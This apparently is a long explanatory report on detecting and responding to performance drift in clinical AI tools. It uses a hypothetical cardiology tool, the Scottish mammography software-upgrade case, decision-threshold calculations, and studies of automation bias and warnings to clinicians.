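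The timing of the errors also has to fit the suspected cause, but with so few errors, timing is weak evidence. An unchanged tool makes about five errors in each half of a month. If an update on 16 March caused six more, the team would see about five errors before it and 11 after. Even if the update had no effect, at least 11 of the 16 errors would fall in the second half about one time in ten.

The real cause may not be on the list. The team can still investigate an unlisted cause, but should test it on new cases, because the idea came from the March cases.

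### Three kinds of drift

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. It divides drift into three types. In the formulas, X is the model's inputs, y is the outcome it predicts, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in two batches of data, such as February's and March's.

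Covariate drift is a change in the inputs:

P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X)

For example, if the bulbs in a clinic's eye-test light boxes gradually dim, its patients' recorded eyesight will change even if their eyes have not.

Target drift is a change in how common the outcome is:

P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y)

The COVID-19 pandemic did this to models trained on earlier rates of pneumonia.

Concept drift is a change in the outcome that goes with the same inputs:

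P₁(y | X) ≠ P₂(y | X)

If a new guideline lowers the blood-sugar reading at which doctors diagnose diabetes, some patients with unchanged readings now have the disease.

The types overlap, because the overall rate of an outcome depends on which patients arrive and how likely each kind of patient is to have it:

P(y) = Σ P(y | X) P(X)

The left side can't change unless something on the right does, so target drift always comes with at least one of the other two. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emergency patients have pneumonia, and fever occurs in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. Then 80 of the 170 patients with a fever have pneumonia, or 47%. If an outbreak raises the number with pneumonia to 300 of 1,000, then 240 of the 310 patients with a fever have it, or 77%. Fever has become more common, which is covariate drift, and it has also become a stronger sign of pneumonia, which is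 concept drift.

Concept drift usually lowers a model's performance, but Rotalinti and colleagues warn that a fall in performance doesn't identify it, because the other types can cause the same fall. Take a tool that only says whether a patient is having a heart attack, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. If 25 of every 100 patients are having one, its accuracy is 90%. Any of these changes could reduce that to 84%:

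- More patients arrive with heart tracings that are hard to read, and the tool makes six more errors (covariate drift).
- The share of patients having a heart attack rises from 25% to 55%, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same (target drift).
- A new definition of a heart attack reverses the correct answer for six patients whom the tool would have got right (concept drift).

The type of drift doesn't show how long a fall will last either, so the team has to find the event that caused the drift. A borrowed ultrasound machine and a permanent software upgrade both cause covariate drift, but the borrowed machine is gone in two weeks. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the fictional example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there produces different data for the same patient. Someone who saw only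 the statistics might conclude that the second hospital had different patients.

### Searching in stages

Rotalinti and colleagues suggest searching for the cause in three stages. The team first confirms that performance has deteriorated, then looks for changes in the patients or in measurement quality, and finally reviews how staff assign labels and define the diagnosis. Rotalinti and colleagues present this as a way to rank the likely causes, not to prove one.

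The cardiology team shouldn't follow the order too strictly. It has already checked March's labels and coding. It should start looking for changes in patients and equipment as soon as a month looks suspicious, because searching for a cause would save no time if the team waited until May to confirm the deterioration. A sudden fall suggests where to look, since a new device or guideline can take effect within days, while Rotalinti and colleagues expect gradual drift to take about five to ten years.

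*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care provider that uses a model to predict which chronic patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the patients' results for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. Investigators traced the shift to a new test kit that Clalit had introduced centrally in March. The results would keep differing from the old ones for as long as laboratories used the kit. But lactate dehydrogenase was one of the model's 48 inputs, so the shift may have had little effect on the predictions.

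When a model that reads scans starts to flag more patients, it can be hard to tell whether disease has become more common or a change in equipment has made the images look different. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell that needs no labels. The method estimates the new rate of disease from the model's outputs and resamples the older images to match that rate. If the new images still differ from the resampled ones, their appearance has changed, and a rise in disease can't be the whole explanation.

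The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that adjusting a model for a supposed change in disease rates, when the cause is actually the scanner, may make its predicted risks much less accurate. They also found that, with 250 mammography examinations, monitoring only the model's outputs detected just 25% of scanner changes, while all but the crudest method of comparing the images themselves detected at least 80%.

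Several causes may act at once, and Rotalinti and colleagues consider it an open problem to work out how much each contributes. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes Shapley values, which average the effect of each cause over every order in which the causes could be added. Suppose a new scanner alone would cut accuracy from 90% to 86%, new labelling rules alone would cut it to 88%, and both together cut it to 82%. The scanner accounts for 4 points if added first and 6 if added second, so its share is the average, 5 of the 8 points lost, and the labelling rules account for the other 3. This calculation requires knowing how the model would have performed with only one of the changes, which a hospital rarely will.

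### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested a commercial model called Mia on 55,916 screening examinations from NHS Grampian in Scotland, dated April 2016 to March 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and a screening service would recall women for further tests if their scores reached a set threshold. In this study, the scores did not affect the women's care.

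At the preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had actually recalled 5.0%. Nobody had evaluated Mia on this model of mammography machine before, so the vendor used part of the data to calculate a local threshold of 0.2938. At this threshold, the recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, each at a different time. The AI model had not changed, but information stored with the images showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

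Before the upgrade, Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2%. Afterwards, it ranged from 23.8% to 38.6%, roughly three times as high. The lowest of these later rates, 79 recalls among 332 women, was still more than five standard errors above the highest rate before the upgrade, so one month's figures were enough to rule out chance.

Telling whether the rise in Mia's recall rate would last required knowing its cause. The rate would have stayed high for as long as the machines ran version 1.8 and Mia kept the same threshold. A service that relied on Mia alone and waited several months to see whether the rate fell would have recalled about 200 extra women for every 1,000 it screened.

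The researchers found this cause only after they had seen the jumps, so the objection about convenient explanations applies here. But the explanation fit all four machines, which were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the women attending would have been unlikely to coincide with each upgrade. The human first readers, who saw the same images, showed no similar jump in their recall rate. They recalled between 3.8% and 6.9% of women each month before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it.

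The vendor then set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it. On the examinations not used to set the thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first readers recalled 5.4% and caught 86.1%. Most of Mia's drop in recalls, from about 48% to 13%, must have come from replacing the preset threshold, because fewer than a fifth of the examinations came from upgraded machines. The drop therefore doesn't measure the harm done by the upgrade.

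A new threshold works if the upgrade has raised the scores but Mia still ranks the women in much the same order. When equipment differs, the order may not stay the same, so a team can know why a model is doing badly, and that it will go on doing badly, without having an adequate fix. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial model on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With one threshold for all machines, the model flagged 21 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on a Philips device. A threshold chosen for that device raised the number only to 25.

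A team can sometimes predict whether a decline will last without settling on a single cause. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of Google's mammography model at two London screening services from late 2023, with thresholds set using images from around 2016. In the first two weeks, the model's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. Since 2016, newer machines had come into use and the human readers had become more selective. Both changes were likely to last, so it made sense to reset the thresholds before anyone knew how much each had contributed. After the reset, the model recalled 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. Kelly and colleagues had aimed for no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader, whose rate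 was now 4.7% at both services, so only one service met the target.

### Four explanations for the same 84%

If the cardiology team searches the software logs, laboratory notices and staff rosters and finds nothing, a lasting decline becomes less likely. Suppose such a search would find the cause of two in three real declines and never turn up a false cause. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of a lasting decline from 11% to about 4%. The team can also audit another 300 of March's cases, if the hospital has confirmed that many diagnoses. An unchanged tool would make about 30 errors in them, and a tool with 84% accuracy about 48. The audit would show whether accuracy really fell in March, but without a known cause, only later months can show whether it has stayed down.

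A lasting decline is more likely if the vendor installed a new version of the tool two days before March began. Any harm from the update will last until the vendor fixes the new version or the hospital returns to the old one. If one update in five cut accuracy in cardiology to 85%, the probability of a lasting decline would be 20% before anyone saw March's figure and about 57% afterwards. Normal results in the other three specialties don't rule out the update as the cause, because it may have changed only how the tool interprets heart tests.

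The team can test this by running the new version on the 1,200 cardiology cases from the previous twelve audits, in which the old version made 120 errors. If the new version makes about 190, the update caused the decline, and the team will know within days. Because some labels may repeat the old version's mistakes, cardiologists should review, without seeing either answer, the cases on which the two versions disagree. If the update instead changed the software of a heart-tracing machine, the team can compare upgraded machines with those not yet upgraded, as in Scotland.

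An outbreak or a changed laboratory unit should leave a pattern in the errors:

| Suspected cause | Affected cases | Errors among them | Other cases | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza outbreak | 30 infected patients | 9 | 70 | 7 |
| Changed unit | 10 patients tested at one laboratory | 7 | 90 | 9 |

A winter outbreak of influenza would probably cause a temporary fall in the tool's accuracy. Influenza can inflame the heart, and the tool might mistake the inflammation for a heart attack. In the table, the tool is still correct for 90% of the uninfected patients, and nine of its 16 errors are among the 30 infected patients. If infection made no difference, nine or more of the errors would fall in that group less than 2% of the time.

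The team can also test this explanation with a forecast. Once infections fall to five in 100 patients, the tool should make about 11 errors a month. If it still makes 16, the outbreak was not the whole cause. Recovery may be uneven, because outbreaks can have delayed effects. Rotalinti and colleagues report that cancer detections rose sharply when screening resumed after the pandemic, because many people had missed appointments. The tool may also do badly again next winter.

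If a laboratory changes the unit it reports, the tool's accuracy falls and stays low until someone corrects the mismatch. Suppose one of the laboratories serving cardiology starts to report troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, in nanograms per litre instead of micrograms. A normal result of 0.01 becomes 10, which the tool still processes as micrograms and interprets as a sign of a massive heart attack. To confirm the cause, the team can divide that laboratory's results by 1,000 and rerun the tool on the ten affected cases. If the errors drop from seven to about one, the unit change caused the fall, and the hospital can restore the tool's accuracy by converting the results automatically. March's figure should stay at 84%, because the cardiologists saw the wrong suggestions.

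## How sure a team must be before it acts

The cardiology team may have to respond to March's figure before it knows what went wrong. Finding out for certain could take months, and if the tool has declined, patients would be at risk the whole time. But if a hospital switched the tool off after every month as bad as March, it would lose a sound tool about twice a year. A response is proportionate if its burden matches both how likely a real decline is and how much harm it would do.

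Doctors already require different levels of certainty for different treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very likely. They want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

### How likely a real decline is

Suppose cardiologists had complained about the tool before anyone counted March's errors, and 5% of months with such complaints reflect a true rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after the count:

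odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 5% starting probability that the error rate has risen gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. A month with sixteen errors is 5.4 times as likely at the higher error rate, so the odds rise to 0.284, a probability of 22%. Three such months multiply the starting odds by 5.4³, or about 157, and the probability reaches 89%.

| Probability before the count | After one month with 16 errors | After two | After three |
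|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 23% | 61% |
| 2.2% | 11% | 40% | 78% |
| 5% | 22% | 61% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% | 76% | 95% |
| 20% | 57% | 88% | 98% |

The second row uses the rough base rate from published tools, which suits an ordinary month with no complaints. The last row suits a month after a risky software update. After one bad month, the probability of a lasting decline depends mostly on the team's starting estimate. After three bad months, a lasting decline is more likely than not in every row.

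The starting probability must come from evidence other than the error count, or the team would use March's errors twice. The calculation also assumes the team has ruled out a measurement fault, because a change in coding could produce three bad months as easily as a failing tool could.

The result also depends on choosing 15% as the higher error rate. If the team again starts at 5%, the March data raise the probability to only 13% when it tests for a rise to 12%, and to only 15% when it tests for a rise to 20%. Sixteen errors are at most 5.6 times as likely under any other error rate as under a rate of 10%, so a team that starts at 5% can't get above 23% from March alone.

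### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the tool has declined. Let C be the cost of acting if the tool is sound, and L the loss the hospital avoids by acting if the tool has declined. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the tool may be sound. Not acting has an expected loss of pL. Acting is better when

pL > (1 − p)C,

which means when p is above

p* = C/(C + L).

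Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with L and H with C makes the two formulas identical.

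L is the harm a notice prevents when the tool has declined, minus the harm the notice itself does by taking up clinicians' time, which it does whether or not the tool has declined. If the lost time does 1 point of harm, on a scale the hospital's clinicians have agreed, and the notice prevents 10 points of harm from a declining tool, then L is 10 − 1 = 9 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 1/10.

The table gives illustrative costs for the next month.

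| Response | C | L | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to cardiologists | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Suspension in cardiology | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Withdrawal from all specialties | 96 | 24 | 80% |

One bad month makes lasting decline 22% likely, which justifies only the notice. Three bad months would raise that to 89%, enough to justify any of the three responses. The threshold for withdrawal is set for a fault that probably affects every specialty, such as a bad software update. With the other three specialties still at 90%, withdrawal would avoid less harm, so its threshold would be higher.

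A response can beat doing nothing and still be the wrong choice. As *Rational decision making in medicine* explains, expected utility theory tells a decision-maker with several options to choose the one with the best expected result. Here that is the response with the lowest expected loss, or equivalently the largest expected gain over doing nothing, pL − (1 − p)C:

| Evidence | Probability of decline | Notice | Suspension | Withdrawal |
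|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad month | 22% | +1.2 | −11.1 | −69.4 |
| Two bad months | 61% | +5.1 | +4.2 | −23.4 |
| Three bad months | 89% | +7.9 | +15.7 | +11.1 |

After two bad months, the probability of lasting decline is above the 50% threshold for suspension, but the notice is still slightly better. Suspension becomes the best choice only above 63%, and withdrawal only above 95%. A team that always chose the strongest response whose threshold had been passed would suspend the tool too early and withdraw it much too early.

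How serious the harms are depends partly on values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how heavily the decision-maker counts the harms of acting. If cardiologists found the notice twice as burdensome, its threshold would double to 20%, and the March data would still just justify it. If they found it three times as burdensome, the threshold would rise to 30%, and the March data would no longer justify the notice.

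### What more evidence is worth

The team could also run a larger audit before choosing. *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* shows how to calculate an upper limit on what such evidence is worth. This limit, called the expected value of perfect information, is the average loss from not knowing which decision is best.

If the cardiology team knew the truth after March, it would leave a sound tool alone and gain 24 points by withdrawing a declining one. With a 0.22 probability of decline, the average gain would be 0.22 × 24, or 5.3 points. The notice already yields 1.2, so knowing the truth would add 4.1 points. It would add 9.5 after two bad months and 5.7 after three. An extra audit is therefore most valuable after the second month, when the choice between a notice and suspension is closest. A real audit would add less than these figures because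 it leaves some doubt.

### Velocity, magnitude, cause and impact

Rotalinti and colleagues report the consensus of a UK expert group, which judges how serious a drift is by its velocity, magnitude, cause and impact. Velocity is how fast performance is changing and in which direction. Magnitude is the size of the change, which a team might measure as a fall in AUC or as the share of patients whose care would differ. Impact is mainly the harm to patients, but it also includes breaches of medical device or data protection law, unequal effects on protected groups, and extra work for staff.

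In the threshold formula, magnitude and impact determine L. Evidence about the cause changes p, and it also changes L, because the cause affects how long the harm will last. Velocity determines how much harm could build up before the next monthly figure.

The group recommends setting a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance. A sudden drift can cross both before anyone reviews it, while a slow one may stay below the action threshold for a long time. Triage and diagnostic tools may need much lower thresholds than screening tools, because even a small rise in missed cases can endanger patients.

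In one example from Rotalinti and colleagues, a sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage system may call for temporary suspension, an urgent investigation or a report to the authorities. In another, a gradual, small drift in a screening or decision-support system may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration during routine maintenance.

The examples differ in speed, size and type of tool all at once, so they are little help in judging a slow decline in a triage tool. If such a tool lost half a percentage point of accuracy a month, it would be six points worse after a year, and its errors would then do as much harm as after a sudden six-point fall. The slow decline gives the hospital more time to prepare, but the eventual harm is no more acceptable.

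The thresholds also apply to the size of the drift, which a team can only estimate. A team may see 84% accuracy in 100 cases even if there has been no drift. The cardiology team can avoid this problem by basing its thresholds on the probability of decline, issuing a warning at 10% and acting at 63%.

### The same six-point drop in three tools

Suppose three tools each lose six points of accuracy, and the evidence of decline is equally strong for all three.

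The first tool helps triage strokes by looking for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in a major brain artery that specialists can often clear if they act quickly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion*, pooled ten studies of software that reads plain CT scans, which are often available before the more detailed scan that confirms a blockage. The first and last rows of the table use their estimates for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have an occlusion. The middle rows add 60 errors, a six-point drop.

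| | Occlusions found | Occlusions missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool as tested | 156 | 44 | 92 | 86.4% |
| Tool with 60 more misses | 96 | 104 | 92 | 80.4% |
| Tool with 60 more false alarms | 156 | 44 | 152 | 80.4% |
| Expert readers | 125 | 75 | 112 | 81.3% |

The two middle rows have the same accuracy but very different consequences. The review cites an analysis in which each hour's delay in restoring blood flow cut the share of patients who regained independence by 5.2 percentage points. If the 60 extra missed patients each lost an hour, about three fewer would regain independence. Sixty extra false alarms would instead mean unnecessary scans and calls to the stroke team.

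Net benefit takes this difference into account. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives the formula

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ),

where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of patients, and pₜ the probability of disease at which a clinician would be indifferent between acting and not acting. If the stroke team would order the detailed scan for anyone with at least a 5% chance of an occlusion, one missed occlusion counts as much as 19 false alarms. The 60 misses then reduce net benefit by 60 per 1,000 patients, and the 60 false alarms reduce it by about 3.

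Suspending a stroke tool at the first sign of extra misses harms patients if the tool is still sound. Suppose, to simplify, that the hospital relies only on the tool while it is on and only on expert readers while it is off. Suspending a sound tool would then cause 31 more missed occlusions per 1,000 patients, and suspending the degraded one would prevent 29. Counting only these misses, suspension is justified when the probability that the tool has degraded exceeds 31/(31 + 29), or 52%. If the hospital could give every suspected stroke patient the detailed scan during a suspension, the harm of suspending a sound tool would shrink to the burden of the extra scans, and the threshold would be far lower.

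The estimates behind this threshold are uncertain because all ten studies used past cases, and the reviewers rate the comparison with human readers as low-certainty evidence. The evidence that stroke software can speed up care is better. *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions* cites a randomized trial that linked such software to shorter treatment delays, though the software in that trial read the more detailed scans. False alarms can also lead to missed strokes. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* reports false alerts in up to 20% to 30% of cases in routine use and warns that clinicians may become less responsive to them.

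The second tool replaces one of the two people who read each mammogram in breast screening. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on the past mammograms of 45,602 women in London. When the first reader and the AI disagreed, a pair of human readers made the final decision, a step called arbitration. One of the two screening centres also sent every case to arbitration where the first reader and the AI agreed that the woman should be recalled.

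Only about 16 in every 1,000 women had a cancer that this screening found or that appeared in the next 39 months, so at least 44 of the 60 extra errors per 1,000 women would have to be false alarms. Arbitration would catch many of them. In the study, it raised specificity in the AI arm from 88.2% to 96.8%, removing nearly three-quarters of the false recalls. If it removed the same share of 60 extra false alarms, about 16 more women per 1,000 would be recalled unnecessarily. Arbitrators would also have more cases to review, and they already had 53% more with AI than with two human readers.

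A warning to the arbitrators may be enough for this kind of decline, but a loss of sensitivity would be more serious and much harder to see. If the tool missed six more of every 100 cancers, its accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. Arbitration can't help when both the tool and the first reader miss a cancer, and arbitrators can also overrule correct warnings. They overruled the AI's correct recall of 93 women with cancer, although screening had originally found only 13 of those cancers and the rest appeared later.

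Other studies also suggest that a hospital shouldn't count on human readers to correct every AI error. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, final sensitivity was 85.2% when a human second reader followed an AI first reader and 90.7% when the first reader was a radiologist. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that using AI as an independent reader changed recalls by −20% to +90%, depending partly on arbitration rules. The same fall in a tool's accuracy can therefore do much more harm at one screening centre than at another.

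The third tool drafts clinical notes, and the share that passes review falls from 90% to 84%. DiMe, a professional society for digital medicine, names confident but incorrect text as the main risk of such tools. A note with an invented drug dose lowers the pass rate as much as one with a clumsy sentence, so the team has to read the failed notes before it can estimate L.

The harm also depends on how carefully clinicians check the drafts. Suppose 60 more notes in every 1,000 contain an error, and one error in ten could harm a patient if left in the record. If clinicians correct 90% of the errors, six remain, and on average fewer than one of those could harm a patient. If they correct only half, 30 remain and about three could cause harm. A notice telling clinicians to check doses and allergies takes little effort and could prevent much of this harm. A team would have reason to suspend the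 tool at a lower probability of decline if the new errors were mostly in medication instructions.

### Rules written in advance or case-by-case judgement

A hospital can decide in advance how it will respond to each level of evidence, or it can have a committee judge each bad month as it comes. Informal judgement seems common outside medicine. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), most teams that run machine-learning systems rely on ad hoc habits, such as retraining every night or whenever someone notices a problem. Researchers have focused on detecting drift and have written much less about when it justifies a response.

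The main argument for fixed rules is that a team can calculate their error rates beforehand. Dolin and colleagues criticise current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. A committee that chooses its test and decides how to weigh the possible errors after seeing a month's figure can justify almost any decision, as the heart transplant data from St George's Hospital showed. Fixed rules also save time when a tool is harming patients.

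*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a rule for a hypothetical sepsis model. When calibration worsens among patients aged 70 or over, the hospital automatically switches off alerts for that group and then investigates. This protects older patients quickly if the model has failed, but deprives them of useful warnings if the change was due to chance. A hospital that applied the rule to many small groups would often switch off a sound model, unless its trigger limits allowed for sampling error.

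The cardiology team could base a rule on its CUSUM, because the chart's total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the data since the total last left zero. The team would issue a notice at a total of 1.6, which raises the probability of decline from 2.2% to 10%, and suspend the tool in cardiology at 4.3, at which the probability is 63%. March's total of 1.69 would trigger the notice, and if the tool kept making 16 errors a month, May's total of 5.06 would trigger the suspension. With four sound specialties, the hospital would issue about two unnecessary notices a year, or slightly more.

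No rule covers every situation. If the hospital had borrowed a faulty ultrasound machine and returned it on 31 March, a notice in April would do little good. If the vendor had updated the tool just before March, the starting probability would be 20% instead of 2.2%, and a second bad month would be enough to justify suspension, whereas a rule based only on the chart would require a third.

Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, recommend warning and stop thresholds for tools that read tissue slides, with temporary suspension when safety is threatened. They propose no universal numerical cutoff and treat retraining as an option once the team has investigated the cause. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, likewise recommends setting clinically relevant thresholds in advance and looking for the precise cause before changing the model. *Artificial Intelligence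 in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also recommends predefined indicators, and bases the choice between recalibrating, restricting and withdrawing a tool on the level of risk.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few direct tests of graded rules, though it comes from outside medicine. Its policy retrains a model only when a detector signals drift, enough labels have arrived and performance has measurably fallen. If drift is suspected but the other conditions aren't met, the policy alerts a person. If a retrained model does badly in a trial run, the policy restores the old one.

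The researchers compared this policy with six others on 13 streams of data. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. They had predicted that the graded policy would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but it did. When the penalty for retraining was small, policies that retrained often scored higher. With larger penalties, the graded policy beat retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing, but it beat all three at once on only four streams and within a limited range of penalties. A hospital that copies another's rules may therefore get poor results if retraining, alerts and rollbacks are more or less of a burden there.

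The cardiology team can combine rules with judgement. Before it sees a bad month, it writes down the consequences of acting and of waiting, the thresholds, and who decides. When a figure crosses a threshold, the planned response takes effect by default. The team can depart from it if evidence about the cause changes its estimate of the probability of decline or the likely harm, and should record its reasons. No one has shown that this arrangement improves patient outcomes. El Arab and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need defined response pathways, but they caution that their review's conclusions are not empirically validated standards.

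## Cautioning clinicians while the evidence is incomplete

Based on March's figure alone, the chance of a lasting decline is 22%, which justifies a notice to cardiologists because it is above the 10% threshold for sending one. The team set that threshold by guessing that, if the tool has declined, a notice would prevent ten times as much harm as it causes by taking up cardiologists' time. If a notice prevented only three times as much, the threshold would be 33% and the team shouldn't send one. The decision therefore depends on how clinicians respond to faulty advice and to warnings about it.

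### Who issues which warning

Besides a hospital's interim caution, clinicians may receive warnings about a model from manufacturers and regulators, who issue them for different reasons.

| Warning | Who issues it | When | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim caution | Hospital | It suspects a decline but can't yet confirm it | Until a stated review date |
| Warning in the instructions for use | Manufacturer | The product has a known limitation | As long as the limitation does |
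| Field safety notice | Manufacturer | It is correcting, restricting or recalling a device | Until the correction is complete |
| Safety communication | Regulator | It judges that users need to know of a risk | Until the regulator updates or withdraws it |

A permanent warning might cover a lasting limitation, such as lower accuracy in patients with pacemakers. A dip seen in March doesn't belong in that warning because it may be gone by May.

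European Union law requires a field safety notice when a manufacturer acts to reduce the risk of a serious incident. A deterioration in a device's performance counts as a serious incident if it led, or might have led, to death or serious harm. In the US, a manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must report the correction to the FDA within ten working days. Regulators mostly decide for themselves when to publish a safety communication.

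Neither US nor EU device law requires a hospital to issue an interim caution, and issuing one doesn't relieve a hospital of its other duties. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to suspend a high-risk system, and to inform its provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it poses an unacceptable risk to health.

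Many hospitals may have nobody responsible for cautioning clinicians. Gena Lawday, chief quality officer of a US hospital group, told Becker's Hospital Review in *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools* that most organisations may lack a defined owner for AI monitoring. Feng and colleagues propose a dedicated hospital unit that would give users the latest performance figures and could suspend a model. However, the figures alone could mislead users, because even a sound tool often falls below its benchmark by chance.

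### What happens to patients if the team waits

The argument for early notice has three premises: that waiting exposes patients to bad advice, that warned clinicians will use the tool more carefully, and that a notice does little harm if the tool is sound. Waiting for April's figure would do harm only if cardiologists missed some of the tool's mistakes, and experiments suggest that they would miss many.

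In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two cases without AI, three with advice from a standard model, and three with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

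The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions, which regulators had hoped would help users spot errors. The biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when clinicians saw these explanations. The 2.3-point difference could easily be chance, but the confidence interval extends to a benefit of 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't prove that explanations are useless.

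Experienced specialists are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
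|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, notes that the researchers didn't measure how well the radiologists read without AI. This omission matters less for a tool in decline, because a patient who now gets a wrong suggestion would previously have got a right one. If the cardiology tool makes six more errors per 100 patients, and cardiologists respond as these radiologists did, two to four more patients per 100 will get a wrong diagnosis.

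That range may be too high. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the results can't be applied directly to practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 when the AI ran in the background and they couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it suggests that doctors would have made most of these errors anyway. Based on that difference, six more wrong suggestions per 100 cases would mislead the doctor in about one more case, ignoring the help that correct suggestions would have given.

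Cardiologists are also unlikely to discover a decline on their own. Lawday warns that they may see only a gradual loss of reliability, with no clear failure. Digital Health Insights describes a 2026 study in which an AI sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. Doctors tended to trust its classification even when the treatment results contradicted it. The evidence for the first premise is therefore fairly good, although the size of the harm is uncertain.

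### Whether clinicians heed a warning

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which clinicians learned that a tool they were already using might have declined. The closest evidence comes from experiments on general warnings about AI and from the history of drug-safety letters.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked students and online volunteers to play doctors and classify images of tissue by the colour of most of the cells. In the first experiment, with 175 students, a simulated AI gave correct advice on five types of image and always got the sixth wrong. Students who knew nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29% of that sixth type. Those who had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read that 20% were wrong misclassified 13%.

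Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing errors works better than emphasizing accuracy. Their data don't establish this, because the difference between the two wordings was far from statistically significant. The comparison between "20% wrong" and no information is stronger, though it was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. In the second experiment, a general message that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the error rate on the affected images from about 30% to 17%. In a third experiment, people who worked without AI made fewer errors than those who had AI and a warning.

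The warnings in the first two experiments prevented roughly half of the errors. The cardiology team similarly estimated that a notice would prevent half as much harm as suspending the tool. But the participants in the experiments were not clinicians, and they could have seen the AI's mistakes by looking at the colours. A cardiologist who doubts a suggestion may need another blood test or scan to check it.

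The best evidence in doctors comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

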